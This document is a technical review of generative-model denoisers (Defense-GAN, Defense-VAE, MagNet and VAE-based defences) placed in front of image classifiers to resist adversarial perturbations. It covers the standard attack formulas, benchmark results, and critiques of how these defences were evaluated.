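# VAE and GAN denoisers as a defence against adversarial images: Defense-GAN, Defense-VAE, high-frequency-loss VAE and Defense-CycleGAN

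## Adversarial images and the idea of cleaning them before classification

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the subject, credits Szegedy and colleagues with discovering and naming the phenomenon. One family of defences leaves the classifier unchanged and places a second neural network, the denoiser, in front of it. The denoiser takes in the possibly altered picture and should return a clean version. Defense-GAN, Defense-VAE, the high-frequency-loss VAE and Defense-CycleGAN all belong to this family.

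The best-known adversarial image comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and added a faint pattern to it. GoogLeNet then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Each pixel value changed by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Tiny images are also vulnerable. *Defense Frameworks Against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (He, 2024), the dissertation that contains the high-frequency-loss VAE and Defense-CycleGAN, shows an altered image of an airplane that a classifier labels as a deer.

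According to Goodfellow and colleagues, such small changes do so much damage because there are many of them and their effects add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of the n values by ε, choosing the harmful direction from the sign of its weight, the total moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a shift of 8/255 in each moves the total by about 96m, as much as switching 96 values from black to white. Random noise of the same strength does far less harm because it mostly cancels out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

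### Four attacks

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attack may make to any pixel value. Papers state it on different scales, but this report uses pixel values from 0 to 1 unless noted. On this scale, ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) lets an attack change each pixel value by up to eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

Most attacks start from the classifier's loss, L(x, y), a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label y of image x. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the loss down. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to bring the loss up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced along with the panda, does so in a single step:

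x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. FGSM uses only the direction and moves every value by the full ε in that direction.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 120 on the 0–255 scale (0.471), the budget is 8/255, and the gradient at that pixel is −0.0004. The gradient's sign is −1, so the attack lowers the value by eight levels to 112 (0.439). A gradient of −3 would produce the same change. A pixel value of 250 with a positive gradient would rise to 258, which exceeds the 8-bit maximum, so the attack clips it to 255.

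One large step is crude, because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide eight levels away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. This is the basic iterative method (BIM):

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

Clip moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget. Kurakin and colleagues set the step α to one level, and their rule gives ten steps for a budget of eight levels. The pixel at 120 would fall to 112 and stay there if its gradient stayed negative. If the sign flipped after five steps, the pixel would start rising again from 115, a correction that FGSM cannot make. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, FGSM halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier at even the smallest budget,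 but raising the budget to 32 levels had almost no further effect. BIM fooled the classifier more often, with finer patterns.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), from Madry and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), repeats the same clipped step but starts from a random point within the budget. An attacker can run it several times and keep the result with the highest loss. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) reports that runs from many random starts ended at similar local maxima of the loss. Madry and colleagues concluded from these experiments, without a proof, that no attack using gradients alone would be stronger.

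The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, known as CW, turns the problem round. Instead of doing as much damage as possible within a fixed budget, it searches for the smallest change δ that succeeds:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The first term is the squared length of the change. In the untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, f is the classifier's raw score for the correct label minus its highest raw score for any other label. A floor on f stops the search from lowering it indefinitely once the image is misclassified. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the image barely changes and the classifier still labels it correctly; if c is too large, the search finds a misclassification but does little to keep the change small. Carlini and Wagner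 looked for the smallest c that works, using twenty rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each.

So ε is not a natural setting for CW, which returns whatever size of change each image needed. Plotting accuracy under CW against noise level requires an added convention. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) ran 100 optimisation steps with c fixed at 10, then multiplied the finished perturbation by a factor of at least 1 to reach the desired noise level. This search is much lighter than the original, which also has no rescaling step. A figure for "CW at ε = 0.1" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the perturbation was produced. The formula also varies. In He's version, the second term is the probability of the correct label. Carlini and Wagner had compared seven versions of f and found a threefold difference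 in quality between the best and the worst, with a version based on raw scores performing best.

A failed attack proves very little about a defence, because an attack can only put an upper bound on how robust a system is, and a weak attack leaves that bound far too high. For example, defensive distillation, a method of retraining a classifier, had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks then succeeded on every image they tried.

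### The denoiser in front of the classifier

Guo and colleagues write the cleaning idea as h(g(x′)), where g transforms the incoming image x′ and h classifies the result. Their transformations included cropping, JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from small patches of clean photographs. In the systems that follow, g is a trained network called the denoiser, and its output is called the reconstruction.

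A denoiser has to remove the perturbation and keep whatever the classifier needs to recognise the object. These aims conflict because the more exactly a denoiser reproduces its input, the more of the perturbation it preserves. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure how well a defence balances the two. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the system classifies correctly after they pass through the defence. Robust accuracy is the same share for attacked images, under a named attack and perturbation budget.

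This line of work begins with Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then rebuilds it. Their bottleneck reduced the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to 128 numbers. They trained the autoencoder to turn attacked digits back into the originals and to return clean digits unchanged. It cut their four classifiers' error rates on attacked digits from at least 99.6% to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when it was trained on attacks against a different classifier. A second version, trained only to remove random noise, did nearly as well.

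Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and the classifier together as a single network. An attacker who knew about the denoiser could fool this combined network with smaller perturbations than the classifier alone. For their convolutional classifier, the average distortion needed fell from 0.095 to 0.038. They suggested that the autoencoder had weaknesses of its own because it had been trained without regard to the classifier's task.

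### What the attacker knows

Most later results depend on the distinction in that experiment between classifier-only and whole-pipeline attacks. In a classifier-only attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against the classifier h alone, so the denoiser g receives an image that wasn't designed to get past it. In a whole-pipeline attack, the attacker also follows the gradient through the denoiser and directly raises the loss of h(g(x)). Both attacks use the same formulas for FGSM, BIM, PGD and CW, applied to h in the first case and to h(g(x)) in the second.

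The next landmark, *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), uses a denoiser called a "reformer", an autoencoder trained only on clean images, so it needs no knowledge of any attack. The idea is that natural images occupy a thin region of the space of possible images, that an adversarial image lies just outside it, and that the autoencoder will move it back into that region. Separate detector networks reject images that lie too far out. In the easier case, where attacks target only the classifier, MagNet exceeded 99% accuracy on nine of ten attacks on handwritten digits. In the paper's own test of an attack on the whole pipeline, however, the attack beat the reformer every time. The 99% figure also counts every adversarial image rejected by a detector as a correct decision, so it is not directly comparable with the robust accuracy of a denoiser without detectors.

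These results are easy to misread because papers use the same terms for different attacks. Meng and Chen call an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence "blackbox", while Guo and colleagues use "gray-box". The same attacker is "white-box" in Luo and Pfister's *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder* (2018) and in He's main experiments. In the MagNet paper, however, a "whitebox" attacker also knows the defence. "Robust to white-box attacks" can therefore describe either situation, and readers can only tell which from the experimental set-up. Calling the first kind of attack "classifier-only" and the second "whole-pipeline" avoids the ambiguity.

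### Variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks

Ordinary autoencoders gave way to generative models, networks that learn to produce new images resembling their training data. The variational autoencoder (VAE) stays closest to the older design. Its encoder does not convert an image x into one fixed list of numbers. It outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number, and the VAE draws the latent vector z at random from the bell curves they describe. A decoder turns z into the reconstruction x′. Luo and Pfister, who placed a VAE in front of a classifier, give the training loss as a sum of two terms:

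loss = E[−log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

The first is the reconstruction term. Under the usual assumption of Gaussian pixel errors, it equals half the squared difference between x and x′, plus a constant. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, penalises the encoder's bell curves q(z | x) for differing from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1. It keeps the latent space orderly, but the reconstructions lose some detail. Luo and Pfister reduced its weight to get better reconstructions with less randomness, which presumably also lets more of a perturbation through.

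The tests used handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as airplane and deer. Training used only clean images, and the attacker knew only the classifier. Under an FGSM perturbation with a Euclidean length about 12% of the image's, the undefended digit classifier still scored 92.1%, and the VAE raised that to 96.7%. The CIFAR-10 classifier scored 86.6% before any attack. The same relative perturbation reduced that to 10.5%, about the level of guessing, and the VAE raised it to 34.7%. A good result on simple grey pictures is therefore weak evidence about photographs. This also applies to results on Fashion-MNIST, the other dataset in He's comparisons, which consists of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of clothing in ten categories.

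A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no reconstruction term in its basic form. It consists of a generator G, which turns a random vector z into an image, and a discriminator D, which takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real training set. Training pits them against each other over a single quantity:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Updates to D increase this quantity by scoring real images x high and generated ones low. Updates to G decrease it by producing images that D scores as real. A VAE trained with squared error can produce a blurry average of several plausible details, but a GAN's discriminator can learn to treat blur as evidence that an image is generated, which penalises G for producing it. GANs appeal to defenders because the generator's outputs should all resemble clean training images. However, a plain GAN has no encoder,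 so it has no direct way to find the z that would reproduce a given photograph.

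## Defense-GAN: searching for the nearest image a generator can produce

A GAN has no encoder, so Defense-GAN uses a search instead. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) train the GAN on clean images only. For each test image, gradient descent searches for the latent vector z whose generated image G(z) is closest to it, and the classifier receives G(z) instead of the original. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder learned to turn perturbed images into clean ones, but Defense-GAN trains no network to do this and runs a new search for every input.

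Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, developed nearly the same method at about the same time and called it "invert and classify". *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) drops the separate classifier. Its generator also takes a class as input, and the system picks the class that yields the image closest to the one being classified.

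### Training and search

Training the generator requires neither attacked images nor labels, so the same generator can serve any classifier. Samangouei and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), a variant with more stable training. It drops the logarithms from the ordinary GAN loss:

min over G, max over D: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

After training, the generator's weights stay fixed. For an incoming image x, the defence looks for

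z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

Gradient descent starts from a random z₀ and repeats the following update L times, with step size η:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η · ∇_z ‖G(zₖ) − x‖²

Because G is a deep network, this distance has many local minima, and a single run can get stuck in a poor one. The defence therefore runs the search from R random starting points and keeps the closest result. The main experiments used L = 200 and R = 10, or 2,000 updates per image.

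A toy generator shows what the search can and cannot remove. Suppose images have two pixels and the generator can only produce equal pairs, G(z) = (z, z). An attack changes the clean image (0.6, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.5). The squared distance, (z − 0.7)² + (z − 0.5)², is smallest at z = 0.6, so the search recovers the clean image exactly. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first three steps of gradient descent reach 0.24, 0.384 and 0.470. If the attack produces (0.7, 0.7) instead, the generator can match it exactly, so the whole perturbation survives. The search also changes a clean image such as (0.9, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.6), because this generator cannot make unequal pixels.

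The defence therefore needs a generator that can produce nearly every clean image but cannot produce the perturbation. Samangouei and colleagues cite a proof that the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero as training proceeds. The proof assumes that the networks are large enough and that the generator's distribution converges to that of the data. They hypothesised that the search also reduces adversarial noise, and tested this by experiment.

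### Accuracy on digits and clothing

The main experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, four classifier designs and two kinds of attacker. The weaker attacker has no access to the classifier's weights or the defence, and so knows less than one who mounts a classifier-only attack. This attacker starts with 150 images, adds synthetic ones, labels them all by querying the target classifier and trains a substitute classifier on the result. The attacker then runs FGSM against the substitute, hoping that the perturbed images also fool the target.

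The stronger attacker knows the classifier, the generator and the random starting points of the search. Samangouei and colleagues call this attack "white-box", and by their description it targets the whole pipeline. The table gives the range of accuracies across retrained classifiers (those trained on reconstructions) under FGSM with ε = 0.3.

| Dataset | Attacker | No defence | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
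| MNIST | Substitute | 21.3–80.5% | 88.4–93.6% |
| MNIST | "White-box" | 2.2–33.1% | 95.6–98.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Substitute | 20.7–51.3% | 37.2–58.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | "White-box" | 8.2–13.9% | 62.9–89.6% |

Against the substitute attack, the defence recovers most of the lost accuracy on digits but much less on clothing. Part of the gap comes from the size of the perturbation. At ε = 0.3, each pixel can change by up to 76 levels out of 255, and Samangouei and colleagues note that even people struggle to classify the clothing images with that much noise. In a separate test with L = 400, lowering ε to 0.1 raised accuracy from 51.3% to 88.4% on clothing and from 93.1% to 98.6% on digits.

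They also compared Defense-GAN with adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacked images. On clothing images, adversarial training at the matching ε beat Defense-GAN in six of the eight pairings of classifier and substitute. But adversarial training did badly on one classifier design, and it had the advantage of training on the same type of attack used in the test.

The "white-box" rows are hard to believe as a measure of robustness, because Defense-GAN scores higher there than against the substitute attack, even though the attacker knows far more. An attacker with full knowledge can also use the substitute attack, so the best white-box attack must lower accuracy at least as much. The attack tested in these rows didn't, so it must have been a poor one.

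The likely reason is the search. The final latent vector depends on the input through all L updates, so an attacker who wants the exact gradient has to follow it back through each one. Samangouei and colleagues saw this as a strength. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner suspected in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that unrolling the search in this way breaks the gradients. Their own attack later cut MNIST accuracy to 55%. The CW results suggest the same problem. CW has no cap on the size of the change, so a working version should eventually fool any classifier, yet accuracy on digits stayed between 91.6% and 98.9%.

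*Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019), which shares two authors with the original paper, adds to the doubt. It re-tested Defense-GAN on FGSM images computed at ε = 0.3 against the classifier alone. Accuracy was 83% on digits and 34% on clothing, well below the original "white-box" figures for the same attack and budget. The classifiers may have differed, but the gap is large enough to make the original figures a poor guide even to classifier-only attacks. Under CW, accuracy was 96% and 80%, much closer to the original figures.

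### Steps, restarts and running time

Too many search steps, L, can make Defense-GAN less robust. Samangouei and colleagues varied L on MNIST with ten restarts, under the substitute attack at ε = 0.3. Clean accuracy kept rising with longer searches, from 92.7% at 25 steps to 98.6% at 200 and 99.6% at 1,600. Robust accuracy rose from 79.6% to a peak of 93.3% at 400 steps, then fell to 90.8% at 1,600. Their explanation is that a long search begins to reproduce some of the adversarial noise. If so, the generator can produce part of the perturbation, and stopping early is part of the defence. L is hard to set because the best value depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know in advance.

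Restarts matter even more. With L fixed at 100, increasing the number of starts from one to twenty raised clean accuracy on digits from 70.4% to 99.7% and robust accuracy from 53.3% to 94.6%. Many of the errors at low settings therefore come from searches that stopped at a poor match, even though the generator could have produced a suitable digit.

The accuracy figures for clean clothing images need more caution. Retrained classifiers reached 96.4% at 1,600 steps, but none of the four undefended classifiers in the main experiments exceeded 93.5%, and a reconstruction can hardly contain more information about the class than the original image. Classifiers trained on the original images reached 91.3% at the same setting. Lin and colleagues later measured 81% on clean clothing images with Defense-GAN and 92% without it.

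More accurate reconstructions take longer. On a single graphics card, with ten restarts, one reconstruction took 0.17 seconds at L = 50 and 0.68 seconds at the longest search that Samangouei and colleagues timed. Time grew in proportion to L but only slightly with R, because the restarts can run in parallel. But when Li and Ji (2018) processed 1,000 clothing images for *Defense-VAE*, doubling either L or R doubled the total time. The standard setting took 442 seconds, about 50 times as long as their own denoiser. Presumably a large batch leaves the card no spare capacity for parallel restarts. In a busy system, then, the time per image is proportional to L × R.

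### Reconstruction error as an alarm

The search also produces a number that the defence can use to detect attacks. If the generator can produce clean images but not perturbations, an attacked image should end up further from its reconstruction. Samangouei and colleagues therefore flag an image as attacked when

‖G(z*) − x‖² > θ

The threshold θ sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. In the Defense-GAN paper's tests on FGSM, detection improved with more steps and especially with more restarts. Detection became difficult at very small ε, where an attacked image lies almost as close to the generator's output as a clean one.

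Lin and colleagues later measured detection with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Defense-GAN under FGSM at ε = 0.3, the AUC was 0.99 on digits and 0.96 on clothing, so the alarm works well on the large perturbations that the reconstruction handles badly. At ε = 8/255, it was 0.88 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, and only 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Since ε was the same for both, the difference must come from the images or the generator. If a generator reconstructs even clean photographs with large errors, the extra error from an attack is harder to detect.

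### Photographs the generator cannot reproduce

The original experiments did not include CIFAR-10, and the code that Samangouei and colleagues released downloads only MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. Lin and colleagues tested Defense-GAN on CIFAR-10. Their classifier labelled 95% of clean images correctly without the defence, but only 44% after Defense-GAN had reconstructed them. Accuracy was almost the same under classifier-only attacks, at 43% for FGSM with ε = 8/255 and 44% for CW. The search itself lost what the classifier needed in more than half of the images, and the perturbations made hardly any further difference.

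Other groups found the same weakness while testing rival methods. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) shows Defense-GAN reconstructions in which the objects are no longer recognisable. Li and Ji ran the original Defense-GAN code on CIFAR-10 against FGSM attacks generated on a substitute model. Their two classifiers scored 20.2% and 11.7% with Defense-GAN, compared with 14.1% and 10.4% without a defence.

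Colour and size alone do not explain the failure on CIFAR-10. The original experiments also classified CelebA faces as male or female, using images of 64 by 64 pixels, which are larger than those in CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed around 92% under the "white-box" FGSM attack but fell to between 74.7% and 82.1% under CW. With only two possible answers, guessing would score about 50%. Faces cropped in the same way also share a layout, whereas CIFAR-10 mixes aircraft, animals and vehicles against varied backgrounds, which gives a generator much more to learn.

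Squared pixel distance is also an imperfect measure of how recognisable a reconstruction is. Lin and colleagues trained an encoder to predict z from the generator's own outputs, for which the correct z is known. In a comparison on clean CIFAR-10 images with a simpler generator, the plain search had a mean squared error of 0.03 and the encoder alone had 0.10. Yet the classifier recognised 59% of the encoder's reconstructions and only 44% of those from the search, so the image closest in pixels was often a worse picture of the object. Starting a single search from the encoder's guess raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 66% in the main tests, a large improvement but still 29 points below the undefended classifier.

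*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) gives a mathematical reason why even a well-trained generator can mislead the search. Defense-GAN draws z from a single bell-shaped cloud, and a continuous generator can stretch or bend that cloud but cannot split it into separate pieces. If the real images form several well-separated groups, such as one for each class, the generator must also produce images that lie between the groups. The search can then return one of these in-between images, which belongs to no class. The theorem covers any latent distribution made of fewer bell-shaped clouds than the data has separate groups. It proves that such images exist, but not how often a search will return them. Handwritten digits also fall into ten classes, and Defense-GAN reconstructs most of them correctly, so the theorem alone cannot explain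 the much larger losses on CIFAR-10.

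## Defense-VAE: learning to turn attacked images into clean ones

Training Defense-GAN needs only clean images. For Defense-VAE, Li and Ji instead trained a VAE on pairs of attacked images and their clean originals. The trained network cleans an image in one pass, which replaces Defense-GAN's search. Gu and Rigazio had trained their autoencoder on the same kind of pairs; Li and Ji added the VAE's random latent vector and a mix of several attacks.

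### Scoring the output against the clean image

An ordinary VAE takes in an image and learns to reproduce that same image. With attacked images as training data, it would learn to reproduce their perturbations too. Li and Ji therefore give the encoder the attacked image x_adv but score the decoder's output against the clean original x:

loss = −E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x_adv) ‖ N(0, I)), with z drawn from q(z | x_adv)

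The only difference from the ordinary VAE loss is that the encoder's distribution q now depends on x_adv instead of x. The ordinary loss is an upper bound on −log p(x), which takes too much computation to evaluate directly. This bound holds whatever distribution z is drawn from, so lowering the new loss still lowers an upper bound on −log p(x) for the clean image.

Suppose an attack turns the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.6) into (0.7, 0.5). An ordinary VAE that copied this input exactly would have no reconstruction error. Under Li and Ji's loss, the same copy has an error of 0.01, half its squared distance from the original, and only the output (0.6, 0.6) has zero error.

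Training on pairs can also teach a network to undo perturbations that Defense-GAN's search would keep. If (0.7, 0.7) is usually an attacked version of (0.6, 0.6), the network can learn to return (0.6, 0.6), even though (0.7, 0.7) also looks like a clean image. But if half of the originals for that input were (0.6, 0.6) and half were (0.8, 0.8), squared error would be smallest at their average, (0.7, 0.7). In photographs, such averages look blurry.

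### Training pairs and network design

Li and Ji made 12 attacked versions of every clean training image, which gives 720,000 pairs of attacked and clean images for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. Four versions came from FGSM, with the budget ε set to 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. Four came from RAND-FGSM, which takes a small random step before applying FGSM, at the same budgets. The last four came from CW, which has no budget, so Li and Ji varied its learning rate. The attacks were white-box and apparently targeted the classifier that the denoiser would later protect. Training usually took five passes through the data.

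Li and Ji describe using clean images as training targets but not as inputs, whereas Gu and Rigazio had also trained their autoencoder to return clean digits unchanged. This difference matters because most images that reach a classifier in ordinary use are clean. Li and Ji don't report the defended system's accuracy on clean images, so their results don't show how much the denoiser harms them.

For the 28-by-28 images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the encoder has four convolutional layers, which reduce the image to a 4-by-4 grid with 256 values at each position. Two parallel layers then turn these 4,096 values into 128 means and 128 spreads. The decoder roughly mirrors the encoder and has no skip connections, so all information about the image must pass through a bottleneck of 128 numbers, the same width as in Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder. The versions for CelebA and CIFAR-10 are one or two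 layers deeper.

A defender can use the trained denoiser in three ways. The simplest is to keep the original classifier. The second is to retrain it on reconstructions, so that it gets used to their blur and other flaws. The third is to tune the denoiser and the classifier together on a joint loss:

joint loss = Defense-VAE loss + λ · classification loss

The constant λ weights the second term, whose gradient also reaches the denoiser, so the denoiser can learn to preserve the details that the classifier needs. This addresses the weakness that Gu and Rigazio suspected in their separately trained autoencoder. Li and Ji found that joint training from scratch worked almost as well as tuning two networks they had first trained separately.

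### Results against Defense-GAN, MagNet and adversarial training

The table gives average robust accuracy in per cent. The "classifier" rows average over FGSM, RAND-FGSM and CW attacks that use the target classifier's gradients. The "substitute" rows use FGSM images computed against a separate classifier that imitates the target. All FGSM and RAND-FGSM tests used ε = 0.3, one of the four values used in training.

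| Dataset | Attack on | No defence | MagNet | Adversarial training | Defense-GAN | Defense-VAE, original classifier | Defense-VAE, retrained | Defense-VAE, joint tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Classifier | 7.6 | 9.8 | 27.4 | 97.4 | 94.9 | 96.1 | 97.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Classifier | 10.3 | 10.7 | 40.5 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| CelebA | Classifier | 5.3 | 10.2 | 27.9 | 87.4 | 91.6 | 93.8 | 94.4 |
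| CIFAR-10 | Classifier | 5.4 | – | – | 41.0 | 44.3 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| MNIST | Substitute | 48.7 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 91.7 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 98.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Substitute | 26.5 | 40.3 | 58.4 | 49.1 | 76.8 | 80.5 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Substitute | 12.2 | – | – | 16.3 | 34.9 | 40.4 | 41.5 |

Only some versions of Defense-VAE outperform Defense-GAN in the classifier results for digits and clothing, although Li and Ji claim that their system performs better. With the original classifier, Defense-VAE averages two to three percentage points lower than Defense-GAN on both datasets, mostly because it is less accurate under the CW attack. On digits, this version averages 97.5% accuracy under FGSM and 89.6% under CW, compared with 97.8% and 96.9% for Defense-GAN.

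The comparison with a retrained classifier is fairer, because the Defense-GAN figures for digits and clothing, which Li and Ji copied from the Defense-GAN paper, also come from retrained classifiers. In this comparison, Defense-GAN leads by about one point on digits and trails by two on clothing.

Even these small differences may not mean much, because the two groups describe different attacks. Samangouei and colleagues say they attacked the whole pipeline, although their attack was probably weak. Li and Ji don't mention taking gradients through the VAE, so they probably attacked only the classifier. They also don't describe new attacks against the retrained or jointly tuned classifiers. If the test images still targeted the original classifier, some of the gain from retraining may come from replacing the network those images were made to fool.

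The substitute rows provide stronger evidence. On clothing, Defense-VAE with a retrained classifier beats Defense-GAN by 31 points. Li and Ji's attacks left undefended classifiers with 13.4% to 39.1% accuracy, compared with 20.7% to 51.3% in the Defense-GAN paper, so weaker attacks do not explain the gap. In their examples, Defense-VAE often preserves the type of garment where Defense-GAN's search settles on the wrong one.

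For CIFAR-10, Li and Ji ran Defense-GAN themselves. Most of Defense-VAE's lead in the classifier row comes from one weak classifier, a network without convolutional layers that labelled only 61.8% of clean images correctly. On the other two classifiers, Defense-GAN averaged 48.0% accuracy and Defense-VAE with retrained classifiers averaged 47.0%. Both figures are about 40 percentage points below the roughly 87% that these classifiers reached on clean images. The attack budget of 0.3 was almost ten times the 8/255 more usual for CIFAR-10.

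The gain in speed is much clearer. Defense-VAE cleaned 1,000 clothing images in 9.03 seconds, roughly 50 times as fast as Defense-GAN at its standard setting. Its running time is also predictable, because the defender doesn't have to choose a number of steps or restarts. However, some of the computation moves to training, where the defender must compute 12 attacks for every clean image.

### Attacks missing from the training set

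A denoiser trained on attacked images may fail on new kinds of attack. To test this, Li and Ji trained Defense-VAE on two of their three attacks and tested it on the third. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over four retrained classifiers. The paper does not name the dataset for this test, but the figures for training on all three attacks match its Fashion-MNIST results.

| Test attack | Trained on all three | Test attack left out | Left out, DeepFool added |
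|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.1% | 83.8% | – |
| RAND-FGSM | 84.8% | 84.0% | – |
| CW | 83.6% | 38.3% | 81.7% |

The first two rows are an easy test because FGSM and RAND-FGSM differ only by a small random step. When Li and Ji left one out of training, the denoiser still learned nearly the same pattern from the other. Leaving out CW cut accuracy by more than half. Adding DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the classifier's nearest decision boundary, restored most of it. Li and Ji attribute the recovery to the similarity between DeepFool and CW perturbations. Defense-VAE thus worked against attacks very similar to those it was trained on, but not against a different kind of attack.

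Li and Ji do not report how large the CW perturbations were, so the experiment does not show whether their size or their pattern caused the failure. They show a few good reconstructions at ε = 0.05 and 0.1, but they did not measure accuracy at any ε below the training range, including the small budgets common in later work.

Defense-VAE's accuracy also depends on which network the attacker uses to compute the perturbation. Defense-VAE with a retrained classifier scored 85.1% on clothing images when FGSM used the target classifier's gradients, but 80.5% when it used a substitute's, even though the substitute attack did less damage to undefended classifiers. The likely explanation is that the denoiser had trained on perturbations from the target classifier and removed those more reliably.

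In *MAPE*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on photographs. They trained a denoiser on attacks against the classifier ResNet-34, then tested it on attacks computed with either ResNet-34 or ShuffleNet, a network not used in training. Average accuracy was lower for the ShuffleNet attacks, by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 points on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Training on attacks from ten networks, each chosen to differ as much as possible from the one before, reduced the gaps to 0.2 and 1.7 points.

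The same denoiser also handled four attack methods that were not in its training set, with an average accuracy of 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 71.4% on Mini-ImageNet. But all four build their perturbations from the gradient of the classifier's loss, as the training attacks do, so this test resembles Li and Ji's easy case more than their CW case. All ten training networks were convolutional, and accuracy on Mini-ImageNet fell to between 64% and 66% when Liu and colleagues computed the attacks with a vision transformer, a network of a different design. The transformer's attacks did much less damage to the undefended classifier than ShuffleNet's, but they were harder for the denoiser to remove.

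A denoiser could also score well on attacks it was trained on by learning to infer the correct label from the perturbation and sharpening the matching features. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about that label. This would explain a puzzling result from Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*. With their GAN-based denoiser, also trained on pairs of attacked and clean images, the classifier scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM, compared with 89.6% on the clean originals. Removing noise alone should not make an image easier to classify than the original. If the denoiser does use the perturbation as a clue, its score is a poor guide to how well it would handle attacks that leave a different clue or none.

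*Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that attacks on a fixed classifier are themselves fixed and take no account of the denoiser. Training on such attacks, even a wider mix of them, therefore gives no assurance against an attacker who adapts to both the classifier and the denoiser.

### VAEs trained only on clean images

Training on clean images avoids dependence on particular attacks, and Luo and Pfister chose it because they wanted a "universal" defence that would not need retraining for each new attack. They also hoped that the VAE's random sampling would help, since they saw attack and defence as a game in which a player with a fixed strategy gives the opponent something to optimise against. But their attacker did not know about the VAE, so the experiments could not show whether randomness helps against an attacker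 who does.

For larger pictures, they used 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels from a 2017 competition, with Inception v3 as the classifier. Training a VAE on whole images this large would have taken too long, so they trained it on small square patches. The defence cuts the incoming photograph into patches, reconstructs each one and reassembles them, averaging the pixels where they overlap. More overlap gives a better picture but also preserves more of the perturbation. The joins between patches acted like noise and misled the classifier. Applying a smoothing filter to the finished image raised accuracy by roughly ten points on both clean and attacked photographs.

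The table compares two patch sizes with JPEG compression under FGSM attack. Perturbation size is the Euclidean length of the change relative to that of the image. JPEG discards fine detail, and discards more at lower quality settings. The last column is for the pixel average of four VAE reconstructions.

| Perturbation size | No defence | JPEG, quality 23 | JPEG, quality 10 | VAE, 16-pixel patches | VAE, 64-pixel patches | Four VAEs averaged |
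|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 35.0% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% | 84.5% |
| 5.2% | 21.3% | 65.2% | 70.9% | 67.5% | 71.1% | 68.9% |
| 16.7% | 25.3% | 40.1% | 54.8% | 47.0% | 56.3% | 49.4% |

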